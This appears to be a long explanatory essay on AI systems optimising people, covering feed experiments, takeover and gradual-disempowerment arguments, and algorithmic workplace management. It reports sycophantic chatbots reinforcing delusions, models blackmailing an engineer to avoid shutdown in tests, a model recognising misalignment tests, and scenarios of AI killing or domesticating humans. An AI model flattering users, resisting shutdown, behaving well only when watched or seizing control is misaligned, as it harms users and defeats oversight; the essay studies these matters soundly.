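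Severe cases were rare. The most common type, in which the AI could seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In a typical example, the user suspected that relatives or the authorities were watching them, and Claude treated one coincidence after another as confirmation. At that rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and fewer than 1 per cent of those on software.

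The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations (about 720 in this sample), people seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018 per cent (about 270), they had acted against their own values, usually by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had written. Some of the people who sent messages came back with regrets, and one common complaint was "it wasn't me". Most of those with distorted beliefs expressed no regret.

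These users usually took an active part, asking Claude for verdicts and scripts and often building on its answers to ask for more. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Training on these ratings alone would favour the riskier replies, which matches the incentive in Williams and colleagues' simulations, but with real people. This doesn't show that Anthropic's training had this effect. The company also uses other signals, and people who arrive wanting confirmation may simply give a thumbs-up more readily.

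Newer models had not removed the problem by the end of 2025. About 60 per cent of the December conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a recent model. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute this rise to the models, because the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed, and users may have come to trust AI with more personal matters. But the rise is evidence against the hope that more capable assistants will automatically be better for the people who rely on them.

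The figures depend on Claude's judgement. More than 95 per cent of its classifications were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this is a loose test, because it would count "moderate" as close enough to "severe". The harm could also be more common than the study found, since people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how many of these users would have reached the same beliefs through a friend or an internet forum.

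### Do people stay changed?

The best evidence comes from randomised experiments with social media feeds, the largest of which found very little change in attitudes. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, studied more than 20,000 people on Facebook and more than 20,000 on Instagram. For three months around the American election of 2020, they gave some of these people a feed that showed the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking. They reported in *Science* in 2023 that people with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political knowledge, views on issues and feelings about the other party did not change measurably. In a companion experiment on Facebook, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

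These results count against the idea that a feed built for engagement is constantly changing people's politics, and that three months without it would undo the effect. They are weaker evidence about what the feeds had done over the previous decade. A person whose views a feed had shaped for years might keep them after it changed, especially since everyone around them still used the old one. Critics also pointed out that Facebook took emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the standard ranking may have done less harm than it normally would.

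A later experiment on X, published in *Science* in 2025 by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, did find a change. A browser extension used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, and moved them up or down in the feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. Volunteers who saw fewer of these posts felt about two degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt about two degrees colder. Stray and colleagues' alternative feeds also reduced hostility slightly.

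The findings are compatible because the experiments changed different things. Newest-first order removes one ranking rule and lets in whatever people happen to post, including more politics. The extension on X picked out the posts most likely to affect how people felt about their opponents. A system that had learned that colder feelings led to more clicks could choose those same posts, whereas a system that ranked by clicks without exploiting that connection might have no consistent effect on attitudes. So the Facebook results are reassuring about one ranking system at one time, but they can't rule out influence by a system that is better at finding the posts that change attitudes.

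The change was only two degrees, over only ten days. If the effect fades within a month, then feeds mostly affect people's moods. If it builds up, a few years of it could turn a mild dislike into a strong one. None of these experiments can distinguish between the two, and neither can the conversations with Claude, which end when the user closes the window. Testing for a lasting preference shift would mean randomly assigning similar people different assistants, taking the assistants away, and asking months later what they wanted and believed. OpenAI already had part of that design when it tested its flattering model on a small group of users before the launch, but it measured which version they liked and how much they used it.

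## Could it end in a catastrophe for humanity?

Shifting people's feelings by two degrees, as a feed can, is far less than reshaping the human species. There are two arguments for how AI could get that far. In the first, a single AI becomes powerful enough to arrange the world as it likes, and it likes people but would prefer them slightly different. In the second, people lose control because companies and governments stop needing them, even though no AI is especially powerful or hostile. Nobody can test either argument as a whole, and most of the support for them is reasoning and invented scenarios. Researchers have directly measured little beyond how far an AI's training carries over to new situations.

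### An AI that cares in slightly the wrong way

The first route has five premises:

1. Developers build an AI that is far better than people at planning, persuasion and technology.
2. Training gives it goals that resemble the intended ones without matching them, including some concern for people.
3. It gains so much power that nobody can correct it or switch it off.
4. It uses that power to bring about the world it most prefers.
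5. That world contains people, or something like people, altered to suit the AI.

Bostrom's AI fixes smiles in place because a programmer wrote its goal carelessly. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider goals that emerge from training instead. They suppose that an AI ends up with something like curiosity and something like a wish to conserve nature. Observers might find these drives humane, but an AI free to do as it pleased might preserve a humanity it had "edited to be more palatable to it".

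Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI that wants to preserve people to a human conservationist. Someone who loves wild places might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat their hosts alive, if it were easy. They sincerely want to preserve nature, but they also dislike suffering, so they might preserve an edited version of it. An AI's wish to preserve people would likewise have to fit with its other preferences, and nobody knows what those would be.

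*Are we the Wolves now?*, a speculative forum post, suggests what the edits might be. People turned wolves into dogs by breeding from the animals whose traits they wanted. An AI might select people for obedience, calm or low consumption, or divide them into specialists, as breeders have done with dogs for scent and sight. The post adds that these people might suffer less than we do and be unable to question their situation. Their contentment would then be no better evidence than Alice's was after her assistant talked her out of worrying about her diet.

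*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), has two endings. In the darker one, a misaligned AI manages the construction of new factories in 2028, telling human workers exactly what to do through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the factories make a million robots a month. In mid-2030 the AI's successor kills nearly all humans with biological weapons because they are in the way of its expansion, and stores scans of their brains. By 2035 human-like creatures, "to humans what corgis are to wolves", sit in office-like settings all day, reading about the AI's projects and excitedly approving of everything.

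The only explanation given in the scenario is that the creatures satisfy some of the AI's drives. Presumably an AI trained to win people's approval has come to want approval for itself, and real people supply it unreliably. A flattering chatbot changes its answers to suit its users, while this AI replaces the users, killing them and manufacturing creatures that give approval more reliably.

### Why would it keep people at all?

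Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect that a superintelligence would not keep people around to optimise them. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* they argue that happy, healthy, free people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. For example, a chess program now plays better alone than in a team with a person. A superintelligence that wanted a variety of opinions could design AI minds that differed more than people do and used less energy. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* they say they mostly expect a superintelligence to kill everyone. They describe an edited humanity to illustrate how partial care could go wrong, not as a prediction.

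In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) says an AI might seek control over people to use their work or to stop them from interfering. Both reasons apply only if the AI is capable enough to control people, but not so capable that it has better workers and people can't threaten it. Bales calls this range a "Goldilocks zone" and allows that it may not exist. In *AI 2027*, it lasts about a year and a half, from mid-2028, when humans are working in factories, to late 2029, when people realise that they are obsolete.

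Even within that zone, paying people might work better than forcing them. War is expensive for the winner too, and people under attack would fight back with whatever AI they still controlled. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* gives the example of bees, which people could wipe out but protect because they pollinate crops. The example is only partly reassuring, because beekeepers also breed bees for gentleness and replace queens whose colonies sting too much.

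An AI that wanted people only for their work would have little reason to breed them. At 25 years each, ten generations take 250 years, and an AI able to run such a programme would have better machines long before it finished. Gene editing would be quicker, but an AI that could redesign people could probably also build robots that did the job better. An AI that found people useful might therefore manage them harshly for a time, but it would be unlikely to domesticate them. Domestication would require an AI that wanted people around for their own sake, or for something like approval that it thought only people could give.

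Bales also argues that AI can gain power without people losing it. He says that treating power as a contest, in which any gain for AI is a loss for people, confuses power over others with the power to do things. A researcher who cures cancer gains the second kind of power, and so do the patients. An AI that gains this kind of power harms people only if it takes resources they need or goes on to control them. He thinks this is more likely if its goals have no limits. An AI told to make as much money as possible, for ever, could always use more resources, unlike one asked to judge a single share purchase within a minute.

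He distinguishes three kinds of loss: domination, where someone has illegitimate power over you; incapacitation, where you can't build a good life; and disenfranchisement, where humanity has no influence over where civilisation goes. People edited by an AI might avoid incapacitation entirely. They could be healthy and sociable and enjoy their days, while the AI decided what they were like and what happened to the rest of the universe.

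Bales ends with ten claims that bear on the case for radical disempowerment, including that some AIs will have unlimited goals and that force will work better for them than trade. He thinks the evidence for the strongest claims is speculative and the matter is unsettled, though he agrees that the case is fairly strong if Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's assumptions are true. Multiplying the probabilities of all ten claims would understate the danger, because disempowerment doesn't require every claim to be true. For instance, the danger from an AI that wanted everyone's land wouldn't depend on the Goldilocks zone.

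### Would a little care be enough?

Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares think that even slight concern for people could help them a lot, because a very powerful AI would have such vast resources. If it controlled the Sun's entire output and gave people a millionth of it, they would have about 20 million times as much energy as humanity uses today. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training on human writing might give AIs roughly the concern that people would feel for an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Few of us would let it die out if we could save it easily and safely. The paper still predicts, as its title suggests, that people will lose control for good.

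Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the kind of care matters more than the amount. An AI that shared every human value except the liking for novelty might repeat the same best day for ever. An AI that behaves well 95 per cent of the time is not necessarily 95 per cent good, because its good behaviour may depend on the situations in which people test it.

A toy example shows why generosity doesn't solve this. Suppose an AI gives itself 10 points for each person who is alive and well, 3 more if that person is never angry with it, and 2 more if they want only things that are easy to supply. Someone who is often angry with it and wants things that are hard to supply scores 10, while an edited version of the same person scores 15. More energy makes no difference, because the AI can already support either version of everyone. Ordinary people are safe only if the AI also gives itself more than 5 points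 for not altering them without their consent.

A female octopus usually stops eating while she guards her eggs and dies at around the time they hatch. Kind people in charge of an octopus civilisation would be tempted to cure this, and might do so before the octopuses agreed that it was a disease. The comparison with AI gives more reason to hope that it would keep people alive than that it would not try to change them.

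Yudkowsky and Soares list many other ways an AI that only partly cares about people could go wrong. It might hold people for ever to the values of the 2020s, or count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematode worms. But a long list of bad outcomes doesn't make them probable, because training doesn't pick goals at random. Developers train language models on human writing, which is full of people objecting to being controlled, and then train them further to be considerate. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by an Anthropic researcher, describes most current models as pretty well aligned. It even calls the choice between what Claude 3 Opus would want on wiser reflection and what a median human would want a close one. This is one researcher's judgement of a chatbot, and the same researcher is still worried about future models.

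The critics have the better argument about survival, since an AI that cares slightly about people has a reason to keep them alive that an indifferent AI lacks. Their argument about freedom is much weaker, because an indifferent AI would also have no reason to alter people. Partial care therefore makes some bad outcomes more likely, as well as some good ones.

### Would the same argument condemn our grandchildren?

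The economist Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would also require us to prevent our descendants from existing. In his summary, they argue that nobody can tell from a mind's training what it will want once it is powerful, and that most of the things it could want would lead it to kill us. Hanson points out that our descendants will also want things we can't predict, and will far outnumber anyone who still has today's values. He also doubts that training reveals nothing about later wants, that joy is rare among possible minds, and that people can influence AI only before it becomes powerful. There might instead be a long period in which people could reward good behaviour and respond to bad.

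Some people reply that AI will change faster than our descendants. Hanson answers that culture changes quickly too, and that he doesn't see why speed in clock time should matter. A stronger reply is that grandchildren begin life dependent on older people and usually become attached to them. They also have bodies that need the same food, warmth and company. An AI might share none of this. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* Yudkowsky and Soares don't object to change as such, since they say they want humanity to transform itself and can imagine loving strange, artificial minds. Hanson defeats an argument based only on unpredictability, but they can still argue that there are particular reasons to expect an AI's wants to be further from ours than a grandchild's.

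Readers of a copy of Hanson's post disagreed about how unpredictable these wants would be. Falk Lieder argued that someone could have foreseen the human taste for artificial sweeteners. Evolution gave people a rough detector for sugar, and a new substance with the right features was bound to set it off. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have predicted poetry or monasticism in this way. Both may be right, because developers could foresee that an AI trained on approval would want too much of it without foreseeing a specific outcome such as an office full of corgi-people.

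Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* reverses the dog comparison by putting AIs in the place of the dogs. Breeders made dogs meek by getting rid of aggressive ones, and developers retrain models that behave badly. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, whom another reader quotes under Hanson's post, adds that an animal is domesticated as long as people control its reproduction, and people still decide which AIs to develop and release. This is a fair description of present-day AI, but it depends on developers keeping control, and selection produces whatever they reward. For example, OpenAI rewarded approval and produced a model that flattered people. Even an AI with real affection for people might restrict their freedom, just as a devoted dog with complete control of the household would probably never let its owner go to work.

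### What has training been shown to do?

Experiments on alignment training bear directly on the second premise. In earlier tests by Anthropic, models from several companies sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training older Claude models not to do this. Training on cases like those in the test improved the models' scores on that test, but not on separate audits in other situations. Training a model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas worked better, and reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero even though it hadn't practised facing such choices itself. Training on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why, also helped.

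The poor result is a case of teaching to the test. The good results count against the strong claim that we can learn nothing from training about behaviour elsewhere. But they don't show that developers usually get what they intend, because a method that works well in one experiment may do less well on other models or other kinds of behaviour.

Good scores can also mislead. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 per cent on Anthropic's tests for misalignment, partly because it recognised them as tests. A model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently when it doesn't. The fourth premise concerns an AI that nobody can stop, and no laboratory can safely test that situation. Developers could still retrain all the models in these experiments.

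### A catastrophe without a villain

Even perfect alignment training would leave the second route open, because an AI that does exactly what its owner wants may still help the owner do without other people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the fullest case for it, which comes down to five premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation.
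2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of these roles.
3. Companies and countries that refuse to switch lose out to those that don't.
4. As institutions need people less, people have less power to correct them.
5. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse, until people can't recover their influence.

The first premise is easy to overlook because every economy so far has needed people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If a country's workers produce 60 of every 100 units of output and half of them go on strike, output falls by 30. If AI takes over nine-tenths of their work, a strike by half of the remaining workers reduces output by only 3. Workers can still vote, but a government that taxes AI companies instead of wages has less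 reason to worry about what voters might do next.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold while people's share of spending falls from 100 per cent to 1 per cent. People can buy ten times as much as before, but AI systems direct the other 99 per cent of spending. This is relative disempowerment, and many people might welcome it. But the amount of land doesn't grow. If land goes to the highest bidder, people might end up with about a hundredth of it and struggle to grow enough food, however cheap their entertainment. That would be absolute disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues compare people at this stage with cattle on an industrial farm, living in a system they neither understand nor influence. The comparison is slightly off, because farmers feed cattle for profit and people in this scenario are no longer profitable.

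The fear of being optimised is closer to what happens before a catastrophe, while people still have money, votes and the ability to complain, and institutions therefore have reasons to influence them. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) argues that AI will make it much easier to pursue goals that are easy to measure than goals that aren't. One of his examples is a police force that tries to reduce reported crime. Suppose a town has 1,000 burglaries a year, and victims report 60 per cent of them. Preventing 100 burglaries reduces the reports from 600 to 540. Making the report form so tedious that only half the victims finish it reduces them to 500. A system that tries both and keeps whichever reduces reports more will keep the tedious form.

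At first people notice such failures and choose better measures. Christiano expects this to become too complicated for unaided human reasoning, and expects people to need more AI systems, with measurable goals of their own, to make the corrections. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, and he calls this ending "going out with a whimper". In the second half of the essay, training also produces systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well while that helps them get it. During a war or natural disaster, many of them fail or defect together, and humanity goes out "with a bang".

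The dog comparison may fit this route better than the first. In a January lecture at Gresham College, Jones (2026) described the domestication of wolves as a result of closeness, not force. Some wolves lingered near campfires for warmth and scraps, and over generations their descendants became dogs. The Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* likewise describes dependence on helpful AI as much likelier than extinction. This route would require no breeding programme, only an arrangement comfortable enough that few people want to leave it. Habits and skills could plausibly change this way within a lifetime, though inherited change would take many generations.

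### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that stories of gradual decline leave out the people who would fight it. Jedlička accuses Kulveit and colleagues, among others, of treating technology as if it developed by its own logic and of counting only the feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also respond with strikes, protest movements and new laws. People also act on what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to make people powerless could cause political upheaval long before AI could do so.

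Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to counter resistance by spending the money to influence public opinion and the law. Christiano expects any country that stops replacing people to fall behind economically and militarily. But history only partly supports the view that resistance would fail. Governments that can live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, as governments with AI might, and many of them are less accountable than other governments. Yet Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore hold if people build them early enough, though Norway still needs its people to work.

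The outcome depends heavily on when people resist. In the strike example, if AI had taken over only a third of the work, half of the remaining workers could still cut output by 20. They could use that power to demand shares in the AI companies or a legal right to human decisions. But Christiano expects people to get richer for a while as they lose control, so it might be hard to organise a strike while it would still work.

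## Who is to blame, and would good management by machine still be wrong?

People who want to resist being optimised must first decide who or what to resist. Labour scholars and critics of the technology industry mostly blame employers, who choose the objective and use software to enforce it. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, think an optimiser can harm people even when its owner means well. Defenders of the software say that human bosses are arbitrary and biased, and that a consistent program can treat people better. If they are right, the harder question is whether anything would still be wrong with software that managed people well.

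### The reverse centaur

The best-known image for the case against employers, the "reverse centaur", comes from the novelist and journalist Cory Doctorow. Automation theorists call a person who works with a machine's help a "centaur", such as a grandmaster who plays chess alongside a program. A reverse centaur is a person who helps the machine. *Reverse centaurs and the failure of AI*, a 2021 post on Doctorow's blog Pluralistic, draws on a newspaper report about warehouse robots. The robots can carry loads all day but are bad at grasping things as different as a saw blade and a bag of plaster, so people do the grasping. A picker who walks the aisles handles about 100 items an hour, while one who serves the robots handles more than 300. The robots took over the heavy carrying, yet Doctorow reports that injuries at Amazon rose with the degree of automation. "The problem here isn't automation,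 it's power," he concludes, much as Zuboff does.

The same device can make someone a centaur or a reverse centaur. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics enshittification comes for AI*, a post about Doctorow's 2026 book on reverse centaurs, reports that he loves the warning system in his car. A private driver usually answers to nobody for these warnings. The insurer's call-centre agents in Rhode Island saw similar prompts on their screens, but a program totalled them for the supervisor. In Lacy's interview *Cory Doctorow*, he says that automation tends to be used to raise quality when workers lead it, because they would spend the time they save on doing the job better. When owners lead it, it tends to be used to raise quantity, because they want to recover their investment.

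Software is only part of the complaint. In Pluralistic's *Checking in on the state of Amazon's chickenized reverse-centaurs*, Doctorow describes workers who must buy their own equipment and still have no autonomy. A company can make workers buy equipment without using an algorithm. In *The contingencies of platform power and risk management in the gig economy*, van Doorn (2024) asks what researchers miss when they treat algorithmic management as the main source of gig workers' subordination. After five years of research on food delivery and domestic cleaning in three cities, he recommends looking at how workers manage risk. A courier without sick pay who breaks a wrist loses income whether a program or a person assigns the deliveries.

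### When the owner means well

Alignment researchers often start with an owner who means well, such as Bostrom's programmer or the designer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's social media feed. If a badly chosen objective is enough to cause harm, replacing a greedy owner with a kind one solves only part of the problem.

Doctorow dismisses the extreme version of this argument. He tells Lacy that stories about AI becoming a god and turning us all into paper clips help AI companies raise money. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur belongs inside AI safety*, a 2026 forum review of his book, argues that we can't judge how capable a product's successors will be from the fact that it is unreliable and overhyped today. (The reviewer drafted this part with an AI model.) The review also treats reverse centaurs as an early stage of the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because people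 who have lost their skills to a machine are poorly placed to correct it.

The reviewer has the stronger argument. An employer needs only a clock and a threshold to turn a worker into a reverse centaur, so Doctorow's complaint about employers doesn't depend on AI staying weak. He could accept that AI will become far more capable and worry more about who owns it.

The two explanations can also be true of the same warehouse. Suppose the pickers would choose a pace of 80 items an hour. The owner, who has to pay for injuries and resignations, would earn most at 100. The software counts only items and sets the pace at 120. The pickers then work 40 items an hour faster than they would like, 20 because the owner's interests differ from theirs and 20 because the metric leaves out costs that even the owner cares about. A metric that included those costs would bring the pace down to 100. If the pickers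 bought the warehouse, the pace would stay at 120 until somebody corrected the metric, though they would probably do so sooner because they would feel the strain themselves.

One rough way to tell the causes apart is to ask whether the owner loses too. Gap's erratic schedules cost the company sales, so a badly chosen objective explains them better than greed does. If the Senate committee read the documents correctly, Amazon's leaders knowingly put productivity ahead of safety, which fits Doctorow's explanation. Facebook seems to have moved from the first cause to the second. It may not have expected its interactions metric to reward anger, but it chose to keep the metric after its own data scientists reported the damage.

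### Are human bosses any better?

A supervisor can give the best shifts to friends or treat someone worse because of their accent, and some workers are glad to be free of such treatment. Shaf Hussain, a London food courier quoted in Green European Journal's *Gigification*, describes the gig economy as "zero rights and zero protection", but he likes having no human boss and doubts that he could ever work for someone again. In Fortune's *Gen Z wants boss to be replaced by AI*, a commentator reads the wish for an AI boss as a sign that people face unfairness, confusion and toxicity at work, which would make it a judgement on their current managers more than on AI.

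Some evidence suggests that managers' discretion makes decisions worse. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Recruits hired after the test was introduced stayed about 15 per cent longer. Managers who overruled it more often hired people who left sooner, so they apparently weren't seeing something the test had missed. But length of stay doesn't measure fairness, and Ravid and colleagues found that monitored workers felt no more fairly treated than others.

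Software that applies the same rule to everyone can also repeat the same mistake with everyone. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting program after it learned from past applications to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's". If five of a company's 50 supervisors underrate older workers, about one older worker in ten suffers, and some of those can ask to move to another team. If a single program with the same fault rates everyone, every older worker suffers and changing teams doesn't help. But a program is easier to test for bias, because an auditor can give it the same record twice with only the age changed, whereas a supervisor would remember the first record.

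These disputes are partly about facts, and different findings would help each side.

| Explanation | Findings that would support it | Findings that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Employers cause the harm | The harm falls when workers set the targets for the same software | Worker-owned firms with the same software harm workers just as much |
| Optimisers cause harm that nobody wants | Well-meaning owners see more harm as the software gets better at raising its score | Owners notice and correct such harm quickly, even with stronger software |
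| Human bosses are worse | Workers with the same targets do better under software than under supervisors | The software makes as many mistakes, and workers find them harder to reverse |

The first two rows could both be right. The third is about which kind of boss does less harm, so it is compatible with either. Most arguments about the third row compare good software with a bad supervisor, or bad software with a good one.

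### Two workers with equal lives

Ruth and Joan pick goods in identical warehouses under identical software. They earn the same pay, and both are equally healthy and content. Ruth can question an instruction and get an answer from someone with the power to change it. She can refuse a task that looks dangerous, and she could find another job within a month. Joan has nobody to ask, refusing a task would lock her account, and every employer nearby uses the same performance records, as in *Manna*. But the software suits her so well that in ten years she never wants to refuse anything or leave.

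Welfarism is the view that only people's well-being determines how good a situation is. If well-being consists of feeling satisfied, Ruth and Joan are equally well off and Joan has nothing to complain about. Some welfarists count freedom itself as part of well-being, but they then accept that contentment isn't enough.

Most people will feel that Joan is worse off, and a welfarist can explain why without giving up the theory. In real life, people who can't leave tend to end up worse off, and readers will find this hard to forget when reading the story. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a new owner resets the software and makes the job miserable, which would lower the well-being of anyone who stays by 40 points. Ruth would leave and lose only 5 points, so her freedom is worth 0.05 × 35, or 1.75 points a year, even in years when she doesn't use it.

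Employers can benefit from it too. In *The Bad Boss Theory of AI*, Sam criticises bosses who see their staff as single-purpose, replaceable cogs, and contrasts American car factories of the 1970s with Japanese ones, where any worker could stop the assembly line by pulling a cord. Sam thinks this partly explains why the Japanese cars were more reliable. If so, Ruth's warehouse would probably be better run than Joan's, and the two women's lives would not stay equal for long.

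This defence works only while something might go wrong for Joan. The philosopher Robert Nozick devised a purer test in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagining a machine that could give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing it was all real. Nozick thought we would have good reason to refuse, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not only to have the feelings that go with them. If he is right, Joan's contentment doesn't settle whether her life is going well.

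Some of the reluctance to enter the machine may come from a preference for what we already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard published a study in which students imagined that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave. When he told them nothing about their life outside, only about half wanted to leave. In any case, Joan's life differs from life in the machine, because she moves real boxes and goes home to real friends. The thought experiment gives a reason not to judge a life by satisfaction alone, but it doesn't show that the power to refuse is what Joan is missing.

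Immanuel Kant's ethics comes closer to that. His rule, from the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), is that we must never treat people merely as means but always also as ends. Doctorow invokes it in his 2021 post but leaves out "merely". The word matters because employers and workers always use each other as means, to get things done and to get a wage. On one common reading, you treat people merely as means when you give them no chance to agree or refuse. Joan's employer, unlike Ruth's, doesn't depend on her continuing agreement.

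Joan's employer could answer that the company pays her well and looks after her health, so it isn't treating her as a mere tool. A Kantian would point out that a sensible farmer also looks after an ox, the animal that Taylor thought his ideal iron handler resembled. The employer's claim that Joan freely took the job ten years ago, knowing the terms, is harder to answer. Kant's rule gives her no complaint if agreeing once is enough, so anyone who thinks she must be able to change her mind has to explain why.

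Philip Pettit offers an explanation in *Republicanism* (1997), where he argues that you are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in your choices as they please. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could start interfering at any time and the slave could not stop him. Joan is in much the same position. *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* (Muldoon and Raekstad, 2022) applies this tradition to ride-hailing and food delivery, and argues that certain algorithms can facilitate new relationships of domination. That fits Doctorow's view that software extends somebody's power. But an AI manager might also dominate Joan if its owner could no longer control it.

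The best reply to Pettit is that ordinary employment already limits what workers can refuse. Most American employers can dismiss people for almost any reason, and a nurse can't turn down a night shift just because she doesn't want to work it. If Joan is unfree, so are many people who have never been managed by an algorithm. Some philosophers accept this. Elizabeth Anderson, in *Private Government* (2017), compares American employers to governments that don't answer to the people they rule.

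It is more useful to treat domination as a matter of degree, which software can raise or lower. Published rules that no supervisor can bend would protect Joan from a supervisor's moods, though not from whoever writes the rules. But shared records and locked accounts make her easier to dominate than most employees have ever been. Pettit gives the best account of what is wrong with her situation, because the only thing Ruth has that Joan lacks is the power to say no. He doesn't show that a machine is a worse kind of boss, because a human manager using the same records and locked accounts would wrong her in the same way.

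### What people say about having an AI boss

Few Americans say they want to work for AI. For its independent telephone poll *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University asked a random sample of 1,397 adults in March whether they would take a job in which the "direct supervisor was an AI program that assigned your tasks and set your schedule". Eighty per cent were unwilling and 15 per cent willing, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. In households with incomes below $50,000, 20 per cent were willing, compared with 11 to 13 per cent in richer ones. Poorer people may be more willing because they need the work more or have worse human bosses, but the poll can't show which.

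YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30* reports a June 2026 poll that asked about each of an AI's powers separately. The 1,126 adults came from an opt-in panel, and only those with jobs answered these questions.

| What the AI would do | Workers who definitely would not allow it |
|---|---|
| Assign daily tasks and set the schedule | 31% |
| Evaluate job performance | 42% |
| Monitor productivity and report to a manager | 43% |
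| Decide on a raise or promotion | 49% |
| Decide whether they or a coworker is laid off | 61% |

Workers resist AI management most where they have most to lose. The 31 per cent in the first row doesn't contradict Quinnipiac University's 80 per cent, because it leaves out everyone who would "probably" refuse, and letting an AI write the rota is a smaller step than having one as a boss. Among workers who use AI at least daily, 69 per cent would definitely or probably let it assign their tasks and hours, against 14 per cent of those who never use it. Either using AI makes people more willing to let it do this, or people who like AI use it more.

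An official EU poll found a similar ordering among Europeans. According to Euronews (2025), 36 per cent accepted AI assessing workers' performance, 31 per cent accepted monitoring and 16 per cent accepted automatic dismissal, although 33 per cent accepted automatic dismissal in Poland. Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) shows that the interviews took place in April and May 2024, the year before the results were published.

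People object less to management by AI when the question is worded more mildly. In Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise but workers remain overwhelmed*, 45 per cent of 2,900 full-time British workers were comfortable with AI "managing or directing aspects of their work", which could mean as little as suggesting their next task.

Companies with something to sell paid for several of the most quoted surveys. Workday (2025), which sells software for managing staff and AI agents, announced that only 30 per cent of workers were comfortable with an AI agent managing them. In Singapore the figure was 8 per cent, according to Workday's *Sharp Contrast Revealed* (2025). But the 2,950 respondents behind the 30 per cent figure were decision-makers and people in charge of introducing software, who are more likely to run such a system than to work under one.

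Workplace Insight's *Third of people think AI would do a better job* reports on a poll of 600 British employees for Careerminds UK, a careers company. In the poll, 64 per cent of directors and more senior staff expected to be more productive with an AI in place of their line manager, but only 26 per cent of entry-level employees did. About three-quarters of the whole sample still wanted a human to give them feedback.

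Resume Now, a careers website, surveyed more than 900 American workers and found that 66 per cent thought AI-led management would make the workplace fairer and more efficient. HRreview's *Move over, human bosses* says that most staff want AI in charge, but in what appears to be the same survey, 62 per cent preferred a human boss and 34 per cent an AI. If so, at least 28 per cent expected these benefits from AI management and still preferred a human. Majorities said that only people could provide motivation and empathy, so these workers may have been thinking more about human company than about the power to refuse.

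## What can limit the optimisation of people?

Several recent laws try to give workers something like Ruth's power to get a machine's decision changed. They restrict the data employers may use and require a person to make or check the harshest decisions. Few limit targets, although targets seem to cause most of the injuries and disrupted family lives. Engineers have proposed software limits that deal more directly with pace and influence, but owners are mostly free to ignore them.

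### Europe's law for app workers

The most detailed of these laws is the EU's Platform Work Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024). It covers people who work through apps for companies such as Uber. Those companies may not use automated systems to process data on workers' emotions or private conversations, to collect data when workers are neither working nor available for work, or to predict whether they will join a union or a strike.

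At least every two years, each platform must evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers. The people who oversee the software must have the training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Only a human being may restrict, suspend or close an account. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and must reply to any request for a review within two weeks.

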